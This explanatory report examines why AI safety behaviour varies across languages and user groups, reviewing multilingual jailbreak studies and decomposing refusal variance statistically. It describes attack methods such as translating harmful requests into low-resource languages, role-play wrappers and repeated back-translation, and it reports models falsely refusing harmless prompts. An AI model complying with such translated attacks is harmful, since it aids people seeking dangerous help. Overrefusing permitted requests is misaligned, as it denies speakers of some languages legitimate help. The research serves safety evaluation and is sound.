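# Sources of uneven AI safety behaviour across languages, dialects and user groups

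## In what ways is safety behaviour uneven across languages, dialects and users?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse help with, say, making weapons or defrauding someone, and to answer nearly everything else. How reliably a model does this varies. It may refuse a request in English but answer it fully in Swahili. Its response may also change if the request is in a regional dialect, or if the user has mentioned being fifteen or being a nurse. Each language, dialect or kind of user that researchers compare is a *group*, and uneven safety usually means a difference between groups.

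### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives it many languages and also a fair amount of knowledge that could do harm. The model learns to refuse requests later, and Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) describe the usual sequence in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers to risky requests, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Testers then try to get harmful answers out of the model, which is called red-teaming, and the developer patches what they find with further training or with filters on inputs and outputs.

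The safety behaviour of leading models works well enough in English to seem "built in" (*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, 2026), but a model that refuses a request in English will often comply in a language with less training text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues give the standard explanation in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Models learn many languages in pretraining, but their later safety training is mostly in English, so they can answer in languages where they don't reliably refuse. Yong, Menghini and Bach describe this with an existing term, *mismatched generalization*, which means that a model's skills extend to an area but its safety training does not.

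The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it properly because developers publish little about their safety data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 top-ranked models that came with a system report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five had reports describing safety training and red-teaming in more than one. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it. Published safety research also focuses mostly on English. The review counted 118 safety papers on English alone at the main computational linguistics venues in 2024, and 35 on anything else.

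### Harmful answers, false refusals and jailbreaks

A model may give harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests more often in one language than in another. Researchers usually measure this with the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and they use the term even when the user simply asks. A model may also produce more *false refusals* in one language, declining harmless requests. These make the model less useful to people who speak that language, and a test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect them. Finally, a model may be easier to *jailbreak* in one language than in another. Jailbreaking means defeating the model with a prompt built to get around refusal, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play.

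These outcomes don't always change in the same way. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measured all of them in English and Korean on fourteen models, using 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless version. When the harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreak prompts, answers in Korean scored about 10 points lower for harm on a 100-point scale than answers in English. Without the wrappers, compliance rates in the two languages differed by only about 1 point on average. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open-weight models from international developers, which anyone can download, complied more often in Korean, by 6 points. Harm scores and compliance rates are different scales, so the 10-point and 1-point gaps aren't directly comparable,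 but that is unlikely to explain why Korean looked safer than English for the open models with the wrappers and less safe without them.

Models refused the harmless twin prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English, so some of the apparent safety in Korean is reluctance to answer. Solar Open, a Korean model, similarly had a low harm score but the highest false refusal rate of all the models, about 19%.

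### Resource levels and judges

Nearly every study uses the *resource level* of a language, which is roughly how much text exists to train on. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with over 1% as high-resource, 0.1% to 1% as medium and under 0.1% as low. These shares are extremely uneven. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English made up 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl and Arabic 0.65%.

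Studies classify languages by resource level inconsistently. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource in the same month that Yong, Menghini and Bach classed it as mid-resource, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) now lists it as medium by Common Crawl share. Swahili is low by that measure, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) treats it as mid-resource because it has many speakers and a fair number of curated datasets. *M-GATE* (2026) puts Korean and Arabic in its top tier, although each makes up under 1% of Common Crawl, and puts Czech and Indonesian a tier below, although their shares are larger, on the grounds that the leading laboratories invest in Korean and Arabic. A claim about "low-resource languages" therefore depends on which list the researcher used, and results for single languages are safer to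 compare. Web share is also a proxy for pretraining text, while the standard explanation of the safety gap concerns safety training data. The amounts of the two probably correlate, but that is an assumption.

Tests also need a *judge*, the person or model that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Because tests now produce thousands or millions of answers, the judge is usually another AI model, and researchers check a sample of its labels against human labels. Deng and colleagues translated answers into English and had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid. In a pilot, it agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used GPT-5.2 and found that it matched two human annotators on 93% to 97% of safe-or-unsafe decisions.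 For a smaller language, one person may do the checking. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) relies on a spot-check by an author who is a native speaker. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a multilingual testing exercise, concludes that AI judges are a promising baseline but still need human oversight where the harm is subtle.

### The first findings, and what came after

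In an October 2023 paper, Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, into twelve languages, then gave the results to GPT-4. Human annotators marked each answer as engaging with the request, rejecting it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with just under 1% of the instructions in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

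The paper's headline figure is higher, at 79%, because it counts every instruction that got through in at least one of those four languages. That figure fits an attacker who can keep switching languages, but for someone who speaks only Zulu, the Zulu rate is the relevant one. The four published rates average about 35%, which is still far above the rate for English.

GPT-4 rejected fewer than 5% of the Hmong instructions, against 17% of the Zulu ones, yet attacks succeeded less often in Hmong. Two-thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 just named the language or translated the instruction back into English. Refusal rate and attack success rate therefore don't add up to 100%, and the shortfall is largest where the model understands the language least, since it can't help with a request it can't follow.

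Deng and colleagues built a test set, MultiJail, from 315 harmful requests in English, 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming records and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated every request into nine other languages, three for each resource level. Every request appears in every language (a *crossed design*), so no language can look worse merely because it was tested on harder requests. Researchers were still using the set in 2026.

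With no jailbreak added, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of requests in high-resource languages other than English and 14.9% in low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 3.6% and 10.2%. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that low-resource languages produce about three times as many unsafe outputs. Much of ChatGPT's low-resource rate came from Bengali, at 28.3%. Removing Bengali from the published average leaves Swahili and Javanese at about 8%, below ChatGPT's 11.3% for medium-resource languages. GPT-4's results depend less on one language. Adding a well-known jailbreak largely obscured the differences between languages, raising ChatGPT's unsafe rate to 72% in English and an average of 81% in the others.

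Later results are less uniform. Lee and colleagues tested thirteen newer models on MultiJail and found unsafe rates of 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are far above those of 2023, but they are not comparable because the models differ and the scoring may too. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 showed almost no gap. Mistral Large 3's unsafe rate was 8.8 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages, and that of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, was 17.4 points higher. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested failed most often in English.

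Other tests still find large gaps. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) measured attack success for Llama 3.1-8B at about 8% in five well-resourced languages and above 70% in a group that included Hindi, Yoruba and Zulu. It counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal as a success. The Hmong case gives some reason to distrust that measure, but the difference is probably too large for this alone to explain. *LSR* (2026) found that refusals of matched harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Most likely, the gap has largely closed for the leading models in the languages MultiJail covers, but remains wide for small open models and probably for languages that get less attention. MultiJail has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on it.

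### A little less safe everywhere, or much less safe in places

All of these figures are averages across languages, which can hide a very low score in one language. In their 2025 review, Yong and colleagues re-examined older harmlessness scores in ten languages and reported each model's worst score alongside its average. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali.

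An average over requests can also hide whether failures are spread out or concentrated. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of 300 harmful requests in English and 10% in Swahili, a difference of 24 answers. Nearly every request may be slightly riskier in Swahili, in which case a second run would produce a different two dozen extra failures. Or most requests may be as safe as in English, while the same two dozen fail every time. The reported rate is 10% in both cases, but the fixes differ. If the risk is spread out, the model needs more general safety training in Swahili or a better understanding of the language. If it is concentrated in two dozen requests, most of that effort would be wasted, and the developer would do better to find those requests, see what they have in common and check that the translations are sound.

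The 2023 GPT-4 results suggest that an instruction's success does not depend on language alone. In Zulu, 53% of the instructions succeeded, while 79% succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. So about a quarter of the instructions failed in Zulu but succeeded in Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. The cause was either how the particular instruction and language interacted or the machine translation.

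That last doubt applies generally. Researchers often call the differences that remain within a language "prompt variation", a term that covers both *request variation*, which comes from what the user asks, and *wording variation*, which comes from how the user asks it. Requests matter because models refuse some topics more readily than others. MultiJail has only one wording of each request in each language, so on its own it can't separate the two.

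The effect of wording on safety seems to depend on the model and on how the wording is changed. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. Ifebi and colleagues used a rougher method, translating each prompt into the target language, back into English and into the target language again. Attack success in Korean for Aya-Expanse-8B, a small multilingual model, rose from 14% with a single translation to 51% with the repeated one. For Llama 3.1-8B in Hindi, it rose from 15% to 48%. The requests were meant to stay the same, but a change in wording can change how a model interprets what the user wants. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 sometimes interpreted "script" in a translated hacking instruction as the script of a play.

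Even with perfect translation, it is not always clear whether two requests differ in what the user asked or in how the user put it. Lee and colleagues moved some of their requests from American to Korean settings while keeping the intent fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 answered in detail when the request was about getting an untraceable gun in Dallas, but refused when it was about Incheon, citing the local legal context. Researchers have to decide which kind of difference the change of city is before they can work out how much of the variation comes from each.

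## How is the variation divided between groups and prompts?

Researchers usually measure variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the contributions from each source can be added up to give the total. For refusals, an answer scores 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. If the model refuses a fraction p of the time, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model always or never refuses and highest, at 0.25, when it refuses half the time.

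### Between groups and within them

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 60% in another language, and testers collect the same number of answers in each. The overall refusal rate is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

The distance of any one answer from the overall average is the sum of two distances: from the overall average to the average for its language, and from there to the answer itself. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, twice their product. Within each language, the distances from that language's own average cancel out, so the cross term averages zero. This leaves the *law of total variance*:

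total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

In symbols, for an outcome Y and a group G, Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)].

In the example, the two language averages are each 0.15 from the overall average of 0.75, so the variance between them is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within English and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within B, which average 0.165. Together, the between-language and within-language variances make up the total variance of 0.1875. The *between-group share* is therefore 12% and the *within-group share* 88%.

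The between-group share is small despite the gap of 30 percentage points because each answer is scored as 0 or 1, so answers vary a lot within a language unless its refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%. The share reaches 100% only if the model refuses everything in one language and nothing in the other. A small share can still matter if the extra harmful answers are dangerous enough.

The law holds for any grouping. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, groups answers by question, which splits the variance of a model's scores into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, applies a similar split to two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both tasks,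 but they were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, and their scores differed more from one table problem to the next.

### Four parts in a crossed design

Dividing the within-group variation requires a crossed design like MultiJail's, in which every request appears in every language. The table below gives invented refusal probabilities for four harmful requests, with the same 90% and 60% averages as before.

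| Request | English | Language B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Fraud | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Malware | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Libel | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The language part is still 0.0225. The four request averages in the right-hand column differ from 0.75 by 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. The request part is the average of the squares of these differences, which is 0.025.

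If the effects of language and request added together, each request's refusal probability would be 0.15 above its own average in English and 0.15 below it in B. Fraud would have a refusal probability of 0.80 in English and 0.50 in B. Its actual values are 1.0 and 0.3, so both differ from these predictions by 0.20. The values for weapon and malware differ by 0.10 in the opposite direction, and those for libel match exactly. The average squared difference, 0.015, is the *group-by-request interaction*.

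*Run-to-run variation* accounts for the rest. A model that refuses the libel request in B with probability 0.4 will refuse on some runs and comply on others, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This variance is zero for the weapon and fraud requests in English, and it averages 0.125 over all eight combinations.

| Part | Variance | Share of total | Share without run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
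| Language | 0.0225 | 12% | 36% |
| Request | 0.0250 | 13% | 40% |
| Interaction | 0.0150 | 8% | 24% |
| Run-to-run | 0.1250 | 67% | – |
| Total | 0.1875 | 100% | 100% |

The interaction is the smallest part of the variation, but it is the most useful to a developer. Going from English to B lowers refusal by 70 points for fraud but only 10 for weapon and malware, so fraud alone accounts for more than half of the average gap.

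Which column to use depends on what the total refers to. A user gets a single answer, and two-thirds of the variance in single answers is run-to-run. Researchers who average many runs of each prompt remove most of this run-to-run variance. With ten runs per prompt, it falls to 0.0125, or 17% of the remaining total. Published shares are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same total. For example, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports shares of the variance of an overall average score. In a safety test, run-to-run variation was large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of that average.

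The four parts also include variation from any source the design does not separate out. For example, the effect of translating one request poorly cannot be distinguished from an interaction between group and prompt, and neither can the effect of a mistake the judge makes every time.

Even the variation between languages is hard to interpret unless every language gets the same prompts. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tests factual knowledge in 91 languages with questions from local exams. The exams differ in subject and difficulty, so the researchers warn against using these questions to compare languages. But each question comes with an English translation, and comparing a question with its own translation is fair.

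### Splitting the Somali results

*SomaliBench Eval* reports enough detail for a similar calculation. It tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful prompts, giving each model every prompt once in English and once in Somali. A Claude model labelled the answers as refused, complied or unclear, and the author labelled the 34 answers that the Claude model declined to judge.

We calculated the shares below from the published refusal rates and the number of prompts each model refused in only one language, giving both languages equal weight. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

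| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Language share | Request share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 62% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 87% | 7% | 7% |

Gemma refused 60 prompts in both languages and 40 only in English, so its overall refusal rate is 80% and the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance between languages is the square of half the gap between their refusal rates, 0.20² = 0.04, which is a quarter of the total. Each prompt's average refusal rate is either 1 or 0.5, so the variance between prompts is 0.06. The remaining variance is also 0.06.

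The request share equals the remainder for both Gemma and Llama because each model refused every English prompt. All the differences between prompts therefore come from Somali, and the calculation counts half of that variation as request and half as interaction, although nothing in the data supports an even split.

The request shares are also too high. Each request's average is based on only two answers, so the averages would differ by chance even if all requests were equally hard to refuse. The standard correction subtracts the remainder from the request part, which gives zero for Gemma and Llama and a negative number for Qwen and Aya. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually set such estimates to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did in a study of automated essay scoring. The results therefore give no evidence that some requests are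 harder to refuse in both languages, but there were so few failures in English that the test had little chance of detecting such a difference.

Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 53 points for misinformation to 80 for privacy. This suggests some interaction, though each topic had only 10 to 20 prompts.

### Why one run is not enough

Each model saw each prompt only once, so the remainder in the Somali results combines interaction with run-to-run variation. If a model refused a prompt only in English, that prompt may be a reliable weak spot in Somali, or the difference may be due to chance. In the invented example, the interaction of 0.015 and the run-to-run variance of 0.125 would be combined into a single figure of 0.140. Treating all of it as interaction would give an estimate about nine times too large.

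Repeating the same prompt separates the two. Two independent runs give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the rate of disagreement estimates the run-to-run variance. For the libel request in B, two runs would disagree 48% of the time, and half of that is the 0.24 found above. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses three runs for this reason in a crossed study of AI judges. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies because the service connecting to the models had returned stored responses. If Anand had not noticed this, the study would have found almost no run-to-run variation.

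Researchers often set a model's *temperature* to zero instead, as in the Somali test. The model then picks the most probable next token at every step, so it nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But as Messing points out, this only hides the uncertainty. Suppose, as a simplification, that at temperature zero the model in the invented example always gives the more likely outcome. It would refuse all four requests in English but only the weapon and malware requests in B. Language, request and interaction would then each account for a third of the variation, instead of the 36%, 40% and 24% that many runs would reveal. This would accurately describe the model at temperature zero, but many people use models at higher settings, where answers vary.

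### The log-odds scale

Adding effects on the probability scale can produce impossible predictions. In the invented example, the weapon request averages 0.95 and English adds 0.15, giving 1.10. Statisticians therefore usually analyse yes/no outcomes in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they have no upper limit.

A *mixed-effects logistic model* adds up the effects on this scale:

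log-odds of refusal = overall level + language effect + request effect + interaction effect

The model treats the effects of each kind as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its variance, giving σ²(language), σ²(request) and σ²(interaction). Romanou and colleagues fit a model of this type to answers to test questions, with effects for language and question but not for their interaction. Item response theory, from educational testing, uses closely related models to estimate how hard each question is.

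The equation predicts the probability of refusal, so it has no term for run-to-run variation. Chance enters only when the model refuses or complies. To calculate a share of the variation, analysts need a variance for that chance on the log-odds scale. They usually assume that the model has a hidden, continuous tendency to refuse and that it refuses whenever this tendency crosses a threshold. If the random part of the tendency follows the standard logistic distribution, its variance is π²/3, about 3.29. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, a guide for health researchers, describes this as the most widely used of several methods.

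The share for language is then the *intraclass correlation*:

ICC(language) = σ²(language) / [σ²(language) + σ²(request) + σ²(interaction) + π²/3]

Language's share of the total variance is also the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind two answers that share a language but not a request. In an invented example, the variances are 0.5 for language, 2.0 for request and 0.8 for their interaction. Run-to-run variation adds 3.29, which brings the total to 6.59. The shares are then 8% for language, 30% for request, 12% for the interaction and 50% for run-to-run variation.

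The figure of 3.29 is set by convention, not estimated from the data. *General contextual effects on neglected tropical disease risk in rural Kenya* uses it for infections, but notes that a hidden continuous scale is hard to justify when an outcome is truly yes or no. Such a scale is more natural for language models, which compute probabilities before producing each word. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, give an alternative, 1 / [p(1 − p)], where p is the average rate. It equals 4 at a rate of 50% and grows as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. *Multilevel Analysis of Trachomatous Trichiasis and Corneal Opacity in Nigeria* instead simulates many outcomes from the fitted model and measures the variances in the simulated data.

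### How the scale changes the shares

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 90% in language B, with no differences between requests. Language then accounts for 4% of the variance on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, it accounts for 30% with the conventional residual variance of 3.29, and 7% with the alternative from Nakagawa and colleagues. If the rates were 55% and 46%, also 9 points apart, all three methods would give about 1%.

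Probabilities and log-odds give different results near 100% because log-odds stretch differences there. When refusal falls from 99% to 90%, the odds of refusal fall from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11. The same factor lowers a 90% refusal rate to 45%. If a change of language had these effects on two requests, there would be no interaction in log-odds but a large one in probabilities, because refusal would fall by 9 percentage points for one request and 45 for the other. Probabilities are better for estimating how many harmful answers users will get, and log-odds for checking whether a language weakens refusal by the same factor for every request.

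An average refusal rate taken directly from a mixed-effects model can make an AI system look much safer than it is in use, because the model averages log-odds rather than probabilities. For example, two requests with refusal probabilities of 99.9% and 50% average 75%, but converting their average log-odds back into a probability gives 97%.

The scale does not always matter this much. Messing analysed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, on both scales. Differences between questions within a subject category made up 72% of the variance of the average score on the ordinary scale and 71% in log-odds. The share for prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Accuracy was around 84%, far enough below 100% for the main result to hold on both scales. Leading models often refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so the choice of scale will affect results more often in safety studies.

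### What else changes the shares

The choice of requests affects every share. If the invented example had four more requests, which the model always refused in both languages, the gap between the languages would fall from 30 points to 15 and the language share from 12% to 5%. The request share would rise from 13% to 26%, even though the model had not changed. A test with many easy requests will therefore make language seem less important than a test of borderline requests would.

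Anand shows how large the effect of such selection can be, though for differences between AI systems rather than languages. In a pilot with 15 systems, keeping only the questions on which the systems' scores differed most raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. The two question sets also differed in size, so selection may not explain all of the increase. Safety researchers would similarly inflate the language and interaction shares if they kept only the prompts that get past a model's safeguards in some languages.

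The share of variance between groups also depends on which groups are compared. When Anand compared only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets. Similarly, a study of English, French and German will probably find a smaller language share than one of English, Somali and Zulu, and neither share applies to languages in general.

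Generalising to other languages would require estimating the variance between languages, and two languages are far too few for that. Even if language averages followed a normal distribution and the test measured each one perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the variance would run from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. With ten languages, it would run from about half to a little over three times the estimate. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself.

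The assumption also requires a random sample of languages, but English and Somali were not picked at random. Somali was chosen because it has many speakers and few language resources. Messing treats test questions as a sample from a larger population but judge models as fixed, because researchers pick them deliberately. By that reasoning, the Somali shares describe only the difference between these two languages.

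Finally, shares become unstable when a model refuses almost everything. Suppose it fails to refuse 1 of 100 harmful requests in English and 4 of 100 in language B. The language share is 13% in log-odds. If just one more of the 200 answers changes, so that 2 English requests get through, the share drops to 4%. On the probability scale, it also falls by almost two-thirds, from 0.9% to 0.3%.

If no English request gets through, the log-odds for English are infinite and a simple calculation gives a language share of 100%. This affects Gemma and Llama in the Somali test. *SomaliBench Eval* gives a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100% for their English refusal rates. Across that interval, with the Somali rates held fixed, the language share in log-odds could range from 37% to 100% for Gemma and from 72% to 100% for Llama. On the probability scale, Llama's would range only from 79% to 87%. A mixed-effects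 model can produce a finite estimate in such cases, but the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

When failures are rare, the estimated split between groups and prompts can also depend on very few cases. In the safety test that Messing analysed, 94% of answers were safe, and the variance came mostly from the 6% that were borderline. The test therefore provided much less information than one would expect from the number of answers.

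### Shares and causes

Most of the language share in the table reflects whether the models produced a recognisable refusal, and little of it reflects whether they helped. A large share therefore does not show that a model's safety training fails in a particular language. Of Llama's 100 Somali answers, 81 were unclear, often because they were incoherent or in the wrong language, and only 12 complied with the request. If the outcome is compliance instead of refusal, the language shares, also calculated for this report, fall to about 6% for Llama, 5% for Gemma and zero for Qwen. Aya's is also about 5%, but in the opposite direction, because it complied with 17 harmful prompts in English and 4 in Somali.

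A follow-up test with 50 harmless Somali prompts supports this reading. Llama's answers were on topic 6% of the time and Qwen's never, compared with 62% for Gemma. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, so it doesn't seem to refuse Somali prompts because they are harmful.

The way researchers define an outcome can by itself create variation between groups. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how individualist AI advice was for users from ten countries, then subtracted a survey score for local values. The intraclass correlation was 0.19 for country and 0.27 for the dilemma in the prompt. But the survey scores differ greatly between countries, so country would account for some of the variation even if the models gave identical advice everywhere. The two figures also come from separate statistical models, neither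 of which estimates the interaction between country and dilemma.

Several other explanations fit the Somali results. The models received an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, even when the prompt was in Somali. The English prompts came from public test sets that developers may have used in training, while the Somali translations were almost certainly new to the models. Three of the four models were also compressed versions, and compression may have damaged their Somali more than their English.

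Romanou and colleagues are similarly cautious about the differences they found between languages, which they say could come from translation quality, the mix of training text, the prompt template or the way models break up words. To test one of these causes, researchers have to change it and hold the rest fixed. *SomaliBench Eval* plans to do this by running the test with the system instruction in English, in Somali and left out.

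## How much of the variation across languages belongs to the language itself?

Language itself seems to explain very little of the variation between two languages with plenty of training text. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) put 363 harmful requests to four models in US English and Mexican Spanish. Language accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their results, and the choice of request accounts for far more. In languages with little training text, language can account for up to a third of the variation.

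### English and Spanish

Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote the requests in English, using jailbreak techniques such as role-play. Each request had a text-only version and a version with both text and an image. Two native speakers translated the requests into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave every version to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni, and collected 5,808 answers. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

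Attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time in English and 22.6% in Spanish. The paper doesn't give language shares, but they can be calculated from these rates. The variance between the two languages is the square of half the gap, or 0.0007, and the total variance is 0.252 × 0.748 = 0.188, so language accounts for about 0.4% of the variance. The last column of the table below gives the same calculation for each model.

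| Model | Attack success in English | Attack success in Spanish | Language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | 0.2% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% | 0.4% |

Pixtral gave over a third fewer harmful answers in Spanish, yet language accounts for only 3.5% of the variance in ratings of its answers. This is the variance of single ratings, so it includes disagreement between raters. Even if that disagreement made up half of the variance, removing it would only double language's share, to 0.7% overall and 7% for Pixtral.

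The overall figure also averages over models whose rates changed in different directions between languages. In a breakdown of the table's eight rates by model and language, the model accounts for 8.3% of the variance, language for 0.4% and the interaction between them for 1.0%. Most of the effect of language in this test therefore depended on which model was answering.

Differences between requests mattered much more than either. In Ford and colleagues' mixed-effects model, the standard deviation between requests was 1.74 on the log-odds scale, so a request one standard deviation above average had 5.7 times an average request's odds of success. If an average request succeeds 20% of the time, a request one standard deviation above average succeeds 59% of the time, and a request one standard deviation below succeeds 4% of the time.

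The variance between requests is 3.03 (1.74 squared), about three times the variance between the four models, which is 1.06 when calculated from their published odds ratios. If requests varied as much for Pixtral as they do for the four models together, they would account for roughly 45% of its variation in log-odds, and language for a little under 4%. The rest would be mostly chance.

Each "request" here is a complete jailbreak attempt, so the variance reflects how skilfully the red-teamer built the attack as well as what the attack was for. Plainly worded requests might differ less. However, the statistical model estimates the average effects of attack technique and type of harm separately, so the 3.03 covers only the differences that remain after accounting for them.

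An earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), found a similar result with the same requests, all in English. It tested the previous generation of the four model families and had 17 people rate the answers. The variance was 3.67 between requests and 0.43 between raters. With the conventional 3.29 added for chance, requests account for about 50% of the variance and raters for about 6%, after setting aside the average effects of model, technique and similar factors.

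In a rough comparison of the two studies, attack success in English fell from about 33% to 28% between model generations, about as much as it fell when the newer models switched from English to Spanish. Pixtral's rate in English fell from 62.4% to 50.5%. The later paper reports a dramatic improvement to 41.2%, but that figure includes the Spanish answers.

### One panel for each language

No rater scored answers in both languages. If the Spanish-speaking panel was more lenient, that would lower every Spanish rate and look like an effect of language. The statistical model lets individual raters differ in strictness, but it treats both panels as draws from the same population, so any general difference between American and Mexican raters would be counted as part of the language effect.

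Chance alone could make the panels differ. Given the rater variance in the 2025 study, two panels of nine drawn from the same pool would typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 in the odds of calling an answer harmful. Adding more requests wouldn't reduce this difference, because each panel would still have the same nine raters.

The published odds ratios make the language effect look more certain than it is. The paper reports ratios of 0.38 for Pixtral and 0.53 for GPT-5, which it presents as the odds of a successful attack in Spanish divided by the odds in English, and no credible difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both ratios appear to measure how each model's odds relative to Claude's change between English and Spanish. On prompts with images, Pixtral's odds of giving a harmful answer were 16.5 times Claude's in English and 6.2 times in Spanish, and 6.2 divided by 16.5 is 0.38. The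 same calculation for GPT-5 gives 0.53.

Claude's own rate hardly changed, so the effect sizes are about right. Direct comparisons of Spanish with English on the five-point harm scale give odds ratios of 0.39 for Pixtral and 0.55 for GPT-5. These estimates are much less certain, however. Pixtral's 95% interval is 0.24 to 0.61 in the direct comparison, but 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison with Claude. The same raters scored both models, so their strictness cancels out when the models are compared, but it doesn't cancel out between languages.

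Averaging the four direct comparisons gives an odds ratio of 0.74. Because the same two panels rated all four models, averaging barely narrows the interval, which would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.2. The ratings are therefore compatible with no average difference between English and Spanish.

Ford and colleagues reply that leniency would have moved every model in the same direction, whereas Qwen Omni's rate went up in Spanish and overtook Pixtral's. Pixtral's odds of giving a harmful answer were 3.7 times Qwen's in English but 0.78 times Qwen's in Spanish. This is a strong argument that language affected the two models differently, since a uniformly lenient panel could not reverse their order. The average effect remains in doubt, because uniform leniency could have lowered all four Spanish rates on top of any real differences. The finding that Claude is equally safe in both languages also remains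 in doubt, because if the Spanish panel was more lenient, matching rates would mean that Claude behaved worse in Spanish.

The panels could also have judged particular kinds of answer differently. Any rating above 1 counts as a success, so the results depend heavily on where raters draw the line between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. The English panel agreed on 52% of ratings for Pixtral, compared with 71% for Qwen, which suggests that more of Pixtral's answers were borderline. The researchers point out that overall agreement within each panel was about equally high, but one panel could still have been more lenient than the other. Having both panels rate the same translated answers would settle much of this.

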